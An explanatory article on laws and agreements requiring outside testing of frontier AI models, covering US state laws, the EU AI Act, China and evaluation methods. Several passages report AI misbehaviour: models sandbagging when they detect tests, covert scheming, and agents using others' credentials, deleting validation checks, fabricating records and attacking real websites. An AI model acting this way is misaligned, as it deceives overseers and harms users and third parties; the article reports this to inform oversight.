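# Compulsory external evaluation of AI developers' systems

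## What external evaluation of AI models is

Compulsory external evaluation is a legal requirement that a company building advanced AI models let outsiders test the models, inspect the safeguards around them or check the company's conduct. It differs from the voluntary system that grew up between 2023 and 2026, in which developers invited testers but could have refused them. A developer is the company or person that trains a model and decides how to release it. European Union law calls this a "provider".

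### Frontier models and why people test them

The models evaluated are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. RUSI (2026), a British defense think tank, describes a frontier model as typically a large language model, often trained with very large amounts of computation, and gives GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples. Such lists go out of date quickly, and by June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR had tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its deployment. Laws that use the concept of a frontier model therefore each set their own threshold.

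Developers find out which particular skills a language model has by setting it tasks, because nobody can work them out from its design the way an engineer can work out from drawings roughly what load a bridge will bear. A developer chooses an architecture, training data and a training procedure. The procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well and does well on further tasks. Abilities such as chemistry or finding bugs come from this process rather than from modules written by programmers, and they end up spread across the weights. Researchers can so far translate only fragments of the weights into statements about what the model can do. Developers can forecast fairly well that a larger training run will give a better model on average, but they are much worse at forecasting which particular skills it will have.

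What a model can do also depends on the tools and time it is given. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, with a tester typing in a prompt as a user would and grading the reply. The same model may be able to do much more with a command line and several hours to work. METR therefore tests agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps, on tasks ranging from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research.

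### One evaluation from start to finish

A developer might want to know whether a new model could help a criminal break into company networks. The numbers in the example below are invented, but the order of steps is common.

The testers first build a set of tasks, for example 40 practice computer systems, each with a planted weakness and a secret string of characters that nobody can read without breaking in. The string lets a program mark the attempts. The testers also time human professionals on the same systems to learn which tasks are hard. Then they give the model a command line, a time limit and ten attempts at each system. If they can, they test a version without its usual safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could do if somebody got round those safeguards.

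If 180 of the 400 attempts succeed, the success rate is 45%. If those successes include at least one on 28 of the 40 systems, the model has broken into 70% of the systems. Both figures describe the same runs, and which one to use depends on the threat. The second is more relevant when an attacker can try ten times without consequence. METR has another measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task.

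The testers then have to read the transcripts, because a model may succeed by taking a shortcut through a badly built task or fail because of broken software rather than lack of skill. A model may also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms because it has detected the test. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company let outside testers read its models' written reasoning for some evaluations. Testers may find signs of sandbagging there that don't appear in the answers. A low score is thus weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that failed to break into a system might have succeeded with better tools.

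The last step is the release decision. The developer compares the result with a threshold in its safety framework, its published plan for finding and managing severe risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, includes a "High" capability level in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Someone has to judge what a result on 40 practice systems implies about real networks with real defenders, and reasonable people can disagree about that. If the developer concludes that the model has reached the threshold, it may add safeguards, limit which customers get access, delay the launch, or decide that existing safeguards are enough. Under the voluntary system, the developer makes this decision even when outsiders produced the score.

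Some external evaluations work differently. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI needed to know whether a malicious actor could retrain them to reach the High level. It did the retraining itself, since few groups outside the large AI companies have the equipment, and asked outsiders to criticize the method over several weeks. It changed the final procedure after their comments, and published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave subject-matter experts a model that answers any request, however harmful, and let them test their own biological scenarios. The experts then judged how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

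### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. Examples include the break-in exercise and the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the organization SecureBio that OpenAI lists among the outside evaluations of its models.

An audit checks a company's conduct and records against a stated standard. An auditor might go through a developer's logs to see whether the developer ran every test promised in its safety framework before launching a model. The auditor does not need to use the model. A developer could fail such an audit even if its model is harmless, or pass with a dangerous model if the standard is poor.

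Monitoring means continuing to observe a model and its developer after a first test. For example, an evaluator might repeat the break-in exercise after each update and read the developer's incident reports between updates.

Outside specialist writing, people use these words interchangeably. In December 2026, six companies that had joined a voluntary White House safety accord promised to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, as quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That could mean an audit, monitoring or a series of evaluations, and the phrase doesn't specify a standard for the auditor to apply. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" to cover outsiders who assess, evaluate, audit or verify. The Center, a digital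 rights group, also warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure, a difficulty that a legal duty to be tested would not remove.

### Who does the testing

A developer is the first to test its own model. Its staff know how they built the system and can test it throughout training with full access. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, credits its members' internal teams with this "deep knowledge" and says that outsiders should complement them, not replace them. An industry body could be expected to take this position, but internal teams do have that knowledge. Self-testing also has a clear weakness, because the people who grade the model work for the company that wants to sell it.

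The second kind of tester is a private organization invited by the developer. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, and has published a report on OpenAI's o1. In a submission published by the OECD, OpenAI says that results from both groups, and from the American and British government institutes, inform its review of models before launch. Commercial security firms such as Irregular do similar work.

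Governments also evaluate models, chiefly through two bodies. The UK AI Security Institute has been building its testing team since November 2023. While it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it described its purpose as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. Governments can contribute classified knowledge. A company testing whether its model could help to build a weapon may lack the classified information needed to write the questions or mark the answers.

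### The voluntary agreements

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, as MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, and by then the government had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after public release. Developers "frequently" provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May 5, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on still-unreleased models.

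In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Britain's AI Security Institute describes "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which its specialists look for weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. Microsoft has agreed to testing by both governments, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

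The American center has since lost two directors, one after four days in April and the next by resignation in July, as Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its remit still rests on "voluntary agreements", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. The story also reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the center's officials report informally to a White House office.

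Private evaluators work under contracts. In METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, METR got technical access to each company's models and reviewed non-public information about their capabilities and controls. It then wrote a private report for each company, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR. In May 2026, METR published a general Frontier Risk Report from the same project.

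The White House said on August 3, 2026 that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a "Paris call" that commits them to permit some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed the call and that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce it.

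### What each side can refuse

Developers can decline external evaluation. As of August 2026, Britain had announced no mandatory testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, and CAISI describes its agreements as voluntary. Developers can also choose who tests their models. In the opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) complains that organizations without a relationship with an AI company often cannot get full access to models and training data.

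A developer that agrees to external testing still decides how much access the testers get. By default, OpenAI gives them models intended for the public. It provides more, such as versions without safeguards, when it agrees that the evaluation needs them.

The developer also controls publication. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI has released, a tester may use its own results for research and academic publication if the use is noncommercial, the tester discloses no confidential information without permission, and OpenAI has approved the text in writing beforehand. "Confidential information" covers unreleased models and their outputs, the tester's work product, and the terms of the contract itself. On this wording, a tester who found something alarming in an unreleased model could not tell the public without OpenAI's consent. Under a further excerpt, however, confidentiality lapses after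 two years except for trade secrets, and noncommercial researchers may publish what they learn from the version that OpenAI has made generally available. This helps little when the tester has studied an early snapshot, or a version without safeguards, that the public never receives.

OpenAI says it reviews texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. These reports are some evidence of good faith, but they cannot show how often a company withheld approval or how much a tester cut in advance. The contract excerpts also allow testers to make disclosures required by law, so a statute requiring evaluators to report their findings would not necessarily conflict with these contracts.

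The developer also controls the launch. NIST writes of "driving voluntary product improvements", and neither its announcement nor OpenAI's excerpts mention any right for the tester to delay a release.

Testers can also refuse, though their refusals carry less weight. They can turn down a job or reject terms they dislike, but they then lose access. They can also decline payment, which OpenAI offers to all its outside assessors regardless of their results. Some do. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though it does use free model access from the companies. A government body can decline to publish, as CAISSI now does. But a private tester cannot easily offend a developer and expect to come back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her: "We have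 to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, but the contracts create this incentive whether or not any particular evaluator gives in to it.

Lawmakers had for some years been asking for AI models to be tested before release. In 2026, AI agents being evaluated for their hacking skills attacked real business and government websites, and more lawmakers began to demand legally mandated outside scrutiny, which developers could until then decline.

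## What makes an evaluation compulsory

An external evaluation is compulsory when a law in force requires a developer to let outsiders examine its models or its conduct, and refusal has a legal consequence, such as a fine, a court order or a ban on selling the model. Pressure from buyers does not make an evaluation compulsory. A developer that refuses testing may lose a sale to a bank or government department, but it breaks no law. The American government's testing agreements do not make evaluation compulsory either, because a developer faces no legal consequence for declining to sign one.

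Many laws about AI testing do not compel external evaluation. Some require a developer to test its own model but do not require any outsider to take part. Others regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. A useful question for each law is therefore what happens to a developer that refuses external evaluation.

### Four forms of duty

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and wants to start selling it in June. Lawmakers have four main ways to get somebody to check the model.

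A rule can make testing a condition of release, so that the developer may not sell a model until it has been tested. Some of these rules also require the model to pass, which means that whoever judges the results can block the release. If a rule requires only that the tests take place, the developer may release a model that scored badly, though it will find it hard to claim afterwards that it didn't know about the results. The developer still decides whether to release the model at all, and unless the rule covers internal use, it can run the model inside the company for months before anyone tests it.

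Lawmakers can instead require an audit at intervals, for example every year. The developer decides when to launch, without waiting for the audit, and often picks the auditor, but it cannot avoid being audited. The weakness of this approach is that if the developer releases a model in June and replaces it in September, an audit in October comes too late to affect anyone who used it.

A third way is to give a public authority the power to test when it chooses, without requiring it to test at all. This is the strictest of the four arrangements when the authority uses it, because the developer chooses neither the timing nor the tester, but the rest of the time the developer carries on as before. How much testing this leads to in practice therefore depends on the authority's staff, budget and willingness to use the power.

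Finally, lawmakers can require the developer only to publish what it has tested. The developer releases the model in June with a report. It chooses the tests and who runs them, and if no outsiders took part, it complies by saying so in the report. Under the definition above, this is compulsory disclosure, not compulsory external evaluation. It is still relevant because American states have mostly chosen this form, and because a developer's published promise can become a duty.

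### Duties to publish in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, is the pattern for the American state laws. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as broad, adaptable models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps). A developer with 50,000 chips, each completing 500 trillion useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 46 days. Later rounds of training count toward the total. If the first run takes 8 × 10^25 operations and a later round adds 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

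Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup with an enormous model but little revenue is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases a model, it must publish only a short report with basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses.

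A large developer must also publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten topics, all concerned with catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. One of the ten topics is the developer's approach to using third parties to assess these risks. At each release, the developer must summarize its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but it may lawfully report that none were involved.

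The legislators explained in the bill's findings that publishing frameworks was already industry practice among the major developers, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough. The law therefore makes an existing practice compulsory without adding a new examination.

Readers of the law disagree about how far it lets the state check what developers publish. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management and empowers government bodies to check their claims. Lawyers at Akerman find no clear mechanism, in California or New York, for verifying that a developer complies with its own framework. On testing, the text of the law supports Akerman. California receives incident reports and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from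 a developer's internal use of its models. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Officials could use these provisions to catch a developer whose documents contradict each other, but the provisions don't entitle them to repeat a test to check the result. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

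New York now has nearly the same rules as California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they bring the act into line with California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The sections listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* range from transparency and reporting to violations and rulemaking, and none is on audits. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and receive the developers' reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

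Summaries of the New York thresholds conflict. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists an extra condition that training must have cost more than $100 million, and a catastrophe threshold of 100 people, compared with 50 in California. These figures seem to come from the version that the amendments replaced. The insurance publisher IRMI gives a definition of a frontier model with California's 10^26 threshold and no cost condition. The definition applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

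There is a serious case for requiring developers only to publish their testing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A duty to publish whatever tests a developer ran stays useful much longer than a law prescribing a particular test, which may be out of date within a year. But under such a duty, each developer still decides whether outsiders examine its systems.

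### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois kept most of California's text and added outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the new audits with earlier laws that rely on documents developers write themselves.

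From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year for an independent audit. A company that enters the category later takes on this duty 90 days after it qualifies. For example, a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 qualifies on January 1, 2029, and its duty begins on April 1. These dates apply to hiring the auditor, and the act sets no deadline for finishing the first report, so the public may have to wait until well into 2028 or later to read one. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

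A developer that hires no auditor faces a civil penalty, so the evaluation is compulsory by any reasonable definition. The developer may still choose its auditor, as long as neither has a financial interest in the other, and it may release models whenever it likes.

The Illinois General Assembly confined the audit to one section of the act, which deals with the framework, the public reports, the quarterly risk summaries and the ban on false statements. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so the audit is narrower than Levi and colleagues suggest when they write that it covers compliance with the act's obligations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, but the act does not require any outsider to test a model.

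The act can, however, make external testing binding indirectly, because it obliges developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a developer's framework says that outside biologists will test every new model before release, that promise has legal force. The auditor should notice if the biologists never came, and the state could seek a penalty. A developer whose framework says only that it invites outsiders where appropriate could comply without inviting anyone. A developer can also drop a promise, since the act gives it 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and a justification. On a literal reading, it could drop the promise on June 1, release a model without outside testing on June 10 and publish the change on July 1. California's law has the same 30-day rule and the same duty to comply with the framework, but no auditor to check compliance.

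From the start of 2027, Illinois also requires large frontier developers to have an up-to-date disclosure statement on file before they build, release or run a frontier model there. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details, so a developer can meet the requirement even if nobody has tested the model.

### California's laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that CIO Dive described as a framework for independent third-party evaluation and audits of AI models. Neither bill requires developers to undergo an evaluation or audit.

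The first, SB 813, concerns independent verification organizations, which are auditors the state designates for their demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to work out how auditors apply, what criteria they must meet and how they can lose the designation. Under the last section, nothing in the chapter requires a company to engage such an organization, or to undergo an audit, as a condition of developing or operating an AI system in the state.

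The same section does give developers a reason to volunteer for an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit done to a recognized standard as relevant, though not conclusive. A developer that expects lawsuits might pay for an audit for that reason alone, but the audit would still be voluntary, since a competitor that skipped it would break no rule.

AB 1405 prohibits auditors from selling or conducting a covered audit without registering with the state, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The prohibition starts on January 1, 2029, the deadline for the state to open its registry of AI auditors. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an examination of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

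The two laws would matter much more if California later made audits mandatory, because the state would already have a list of auditors and a way to remove bad ones. On November 18, 2026, ten weeks after signing them, Newsom published a report with recommendations that point in that direction. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. This goes further than a condition of release, since testing would begin while the model was still in training. The Government Operations Agency prepared the report with four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. Its recommendations do not bind developers unless the legislature turns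 them into law.

### Conditions of release in China and in a US Senate bill

China has required providers of some AI services to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities as a condition of release since August 15, 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. Article 17 applies the requirement to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", which in practice includes most chatbots open to the public. The measures set no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a small company with a modest chatbot may have to file. The requirement doesn't apply to a company that never offers its model to the public in mainland China, however capable the model is.

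A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 allows a provider to do the assessment itself or commission a third party. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The questions mostly cover forbidden content, including political content, as well as discrimination and privacy, so an official learns little from the results about whether the model could break into a power company's network.

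The authorities provide the outside check when they review the filing required for release. Article 19 also lets them inspect a service later, and the provider must then cooperate, explain its training data and algorithms, and supply technical support. Much of the testing is still left to the provider. China's regime is certainly compulsory, but how far it counts as external evaluation depends on how much officials examine for themselves rather than rely on the provider's report.

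In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not deploy such a system without taking part and handing over materials such as code and model weights on request. A developer that did both would meet the condition even if its model did badly. The bill also calls for the department to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, which could be stricter. Congress has not passed the bill, so developers do not currently have to comply with it.

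### Self-testing and a reserve power in the European Union

The EU AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer with 50,000 chips would reach that in under five days. A provider can argue that its model doesn't present systemic risks even though it exceeds the threshold, and the European Commission can designate models below it.

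Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It does not require outside evaluators. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, refers to "internal or independent external testing" and so presents internal testing as an option. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

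Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model without the provider's consent, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It may do so when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2, 2026. It may never order an evaluation of a given provider's model, but if it does, the provider risks a fine by refusing.

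The most detailed European rule on external evaluation is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which is voluntary. Providers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The external tests normally happen before release, as part of the risk assessment.

The Code has two exceptions. A signatory needs no outside evaluators for a given risk if it can show that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose safety it has already established. This spares the signatory from repeating the outside evaluation for a small update, but the signatory makes the comparison itself. The second exception applies when a signatory has looked early enough for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none.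 It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because the field has few qualified evaluators, this exception could apply often.

### A signed accord and an Australian plan

The White House accord of September 2026 is not law, although the president and the heads of six technology companies signed it in public. The companies promised to hire an external auditor, but no statute requires them to, and no court can order them to comply. A regulator might conceivably accuse a company of deceiving its customers if it advertised an audit that never took place. The offense would be the false advertising, so a company that openly abandoned the accord would not be committing it.

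Australia's government announced on November 10, 2026 that it would legislate duties for frontier AI companies that wish to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties, including one to "allow independent evaluation of their models". A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. On the same day, the government released the recommendations of a review into OpenAI agents that had got into a government health website.

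The plan does not yet fit any of the four forms. A duty to "allow" evaluation could mean that the regulator can send testers when it likes, that each system must be tested before launch, or that the company must arrange its own yearly audit. The government has published no draft bill, threshold or start date. Piper Alderman says it is still an open question what the evaluation duty would require and how the law would protect proprietary models. The drafters will also have to decide which risks evaluators should look for, and the Center for Democracy and Technology finds little agreement on that anywhere.

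### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Whom it binds | What needs examining | Who examines it | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The model and its systemic risks | The provider, or the Commission and its experts under Article 92 | Before release and afterwards; under Article 92, when the Commission has grounds | In force; Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |
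| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign the safety chapter | The model, for each systemic risk | Independent outsiders, with two exceptions | Normally before release | Voluntary, but usable to show compliance with the Act |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public generative AI services that can influence opinion; no compute threshold | The service, including its training data and answers | The provider or an assessor it hires; officials review the filing | Before public launch; inspections later | In force since August 2023 |
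| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Compliance with the framework and reporting duties; internal controls | A third party that the developer hires | Yearly from January 1, 2028 | Enacted July 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Same thresholds as Illinois | Catastrophic risks, as the developer's framework provides | The developer; outsiders optional | Report at each release | In force since January 2026 |
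| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as Illinois | Much as in California | The developer; outsiders optional | Report at each release | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 813 | No developers; auditors who want state designation | The auditor's expertise and independence | A state agency | Procedures due by January 1, 2028 | Enacted September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | No developers; anyone who sells AI audits under state law | The auditor's registration and conduct | A state agency | From January 1, 2029 | Enacted September 2026 |
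| White House accord | Six companies, by promise only | "Model safety" | An external auditor that each company hires | Hiring promised by the end of December 2026 | Signed; unenforceable |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developers above 10^26 operations | The model | A Department of Energy program | Before deployment | Proposal |
| Australian plan | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia; threshold undecided | The model | Independent evaluators, not yet defined | Undecided | Announced November 10, 2026; no draft bill |
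| California report | AI companies; details left to legislation | The model | Independent testers | Throughout training, development and deployment | Recommendation of November 18, 2026 |

### A borderline case: the developer that signs the European Code

The EU Code is hard to classify because a developer may sign a voluntary document to satisfy a compulsory duty. Article 55 binds a developer whose model is well above the EU threshold, whether or not the developer signs the Code. Until official European standards exist, the developer must show that it complies either by relying on the Code or by convincing the Commission that it has other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta declined, so it has the same duty but must explain more to the Commission about how it complies.

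Our developer signs. A year later it has a new model that is much better at biology than any it has released, so it cannot claim that the model is similarly safe. Qualified evaluators are available, but they want six weeks and a competitor is about to launch, so the developer releases the model without them.

The developer has now broken the Code. Because the Code is voluntary, this is not in itself a breach of the Act, and the Commission cannot fine the developer for it. But the developer can no longer cite the Code as proof that it evaluated the model properly, so it must prove this another way. Article 55 does not require external evaluators, so the developer might persuade the Commission if its internal tests were excellent. If it fails, the Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55, and the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets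 the amount. The Commission might also decide that it lacks the information to judge compliance and send in its own experts under Article 92.

The external evaluation in the Code is therefore not compulsory as defined here, since a developer can lawfully meet its duty without it. But a signatory that refuses external evaluation takes a legal risk, unlike a company that ignores the White House accord. The pressure to choose external evaluation will depend on how hard the Commission makes it for developers to comply by other means.

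Illinois has a similar but stricter arrangement. Under SB 315, the state is to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that a developer may follow in place of parts of the act. A developer that wants to use one must declare this to the state. Until it withdraws the declaration, any failure to meet the federal document counts as a violation of the Illinois act, even if the federal government issued the document only as guidance. The developer cannot avoid independent audits this way, because the state may designate only documents that require independent audits at least as strict as its own.

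## What is examined, the model or the company

From 2028 the largest developers in Illinois must pay for a yearly audit, but the auditor will not have to test any models. The European Commission can test models under Article 92. A developer could do well in one of these examinations and badly in the other, so a law has to specify what outsiders examine as well as which developers must give them access.

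### Four objects of examination

An outsider can examine a model's capabilities, its tendencies, the safeguards around it, or the company's conduct.

Capabilities are what a model can do when somebody tries hard to get it to. The exercise with 40 practice computer systems measures a capability.

A model's tendencies are what it does when it has a choice. An agent asked to repair a program might repair it, or it might delete the check that reports the fault. It can do either, and testers want to know how often it deletes the check. OpenAI looks for such behavior by giving other AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these searches found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that got in the way, and fabricating records without telling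 the user. None of this takes unusual skill, so a capability test could easily miss it.

Safeguards are measures that keep a capability from doing harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests, or limiting who may use it. Testers examine safeguards by trying to get past them. According to Frontier Model Forum (2025), developers typically assess a model's capabilities and then their own "mitigations", and outsiders can support both stages. This order makes sense because a developer needs strong safeguards only if the model can do something dangerous.

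A review of conduct checks whether the company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could do this. In the least demanding version, an accounting firm looks at published policies and organization charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the most demanding version, experts in the relevant risks join the accountants, the reviewers also interview staff and examine internal reports and technical systems, and the company delays some actions until it complies in key areas. The paper covers voluntary reviews, but a legislature drafting an audit requirement faces the same choices.

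A compliance review checks whether a company does what its framework says, while an adequacy review checks whether following that framework would keep the risks acceptably low.

### A company that passes while its model fails

Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to have the model attack 40 practice systems before each release, with one attempt and one hour for each. If the model breaks into at least half of them, the launch needs the board's approval. These numbers are also invented.

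The staff run the test, and the model breaks into 12 of the 40 systems (30%). The developer launches the model without asking the board, publishes the result and files its reports on time. An auditor checks the logs, finds that the developer kept every promise, and gives it a clean report.

An outside evaluator then tests the same model with better tools, a full day and ten attempts per system. The model breaks into 28 of the 40 systems, or 70%, well above the developer's own threshold. The company has passed the examination of its conduct even though its model has failed the examination of its capabilities. Nobody lied, and the auditor did its job, which was to check that the staff ran the promised test, but that test was too easy. An adequacy review might have caught this, and a proper test of the model would have.

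Audits of conduct are still useful, because a good test result for one model doesn't show whether the company will test the next one or whether it protects its weights from thieves. Some outsiders have also begun to examine companies' own tests. Staff of the research organization Transluce will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI reviewing how well its internal evaluations capture behavior such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026). The pilot is closer to an adequacy review than to a compliance audit.

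### Which version to test

A developer usually has several versions of a model at once: snapshots from training, a version without safeguards, perhaps one that only staff use, and the one that customers get. A test result applies to the version the testers had.

The European Commission published a draft regulation in March 2026 on how it would carry out evaluations under Article 92. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, responded with *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), which recommends that the Commission have access to the model both before and after the developer applies safeguards. This seems right, because evaluators need the unprotected version to find out what the model can do without safeguards and the protected version to find out whether a customer could get past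 them.

Model versions that only a developer's staff use need testing too. OpenAI reports that after incidents during internal use of its long-running models, it paused that use and turned the failures into new tests. It says better results on these tests led to safer behavior in later use. A rule that applied only at release would have missed these incidents.

Updates are harder to write into a rule. Further training can change a model's tendencies, and a new tool can add capabilities without changing the weights. Some developers make small changes often, and a full evaluation after each one would be very expensive. A legislature could require a short, fixed set of tests after each update and a full evaluation after a large one, but it would have to define "large" so that a developer couldn't avoid the full evaluation by splitting one large update into several small ones.

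### When to test

If outsiders test during training, the developer can still change course, and it gets an early warning if it should protect the weights better. But a low score from a half-trained model is weak evidence about the finished one. Testing before internal use protects against harm inside the company, including harm from an agent with access to the company's own systems. Testing just before release examines nearly the same model customers will get, but it happens when the developer has most reason to hurry.

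Evaluators can have very little time with a model before its release. According to Anthropic documentation that Ivanov quotes in a forum post, Apollo Research received an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model in February. Uuk notes that the European draft sets no minimum period for evaluation, though outside evaluators broadly agree that more time makes an evaluation more thorough.

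Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that developers are moving away from a single test before launch and investing in tests they can run throughout development. One reason is that a model may answer a question properly at first but give harmful help after a user rephrases the request several times. A law that requires testing on a single date is therefore likely to miss something, whatever the date.

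### What a clean result proves

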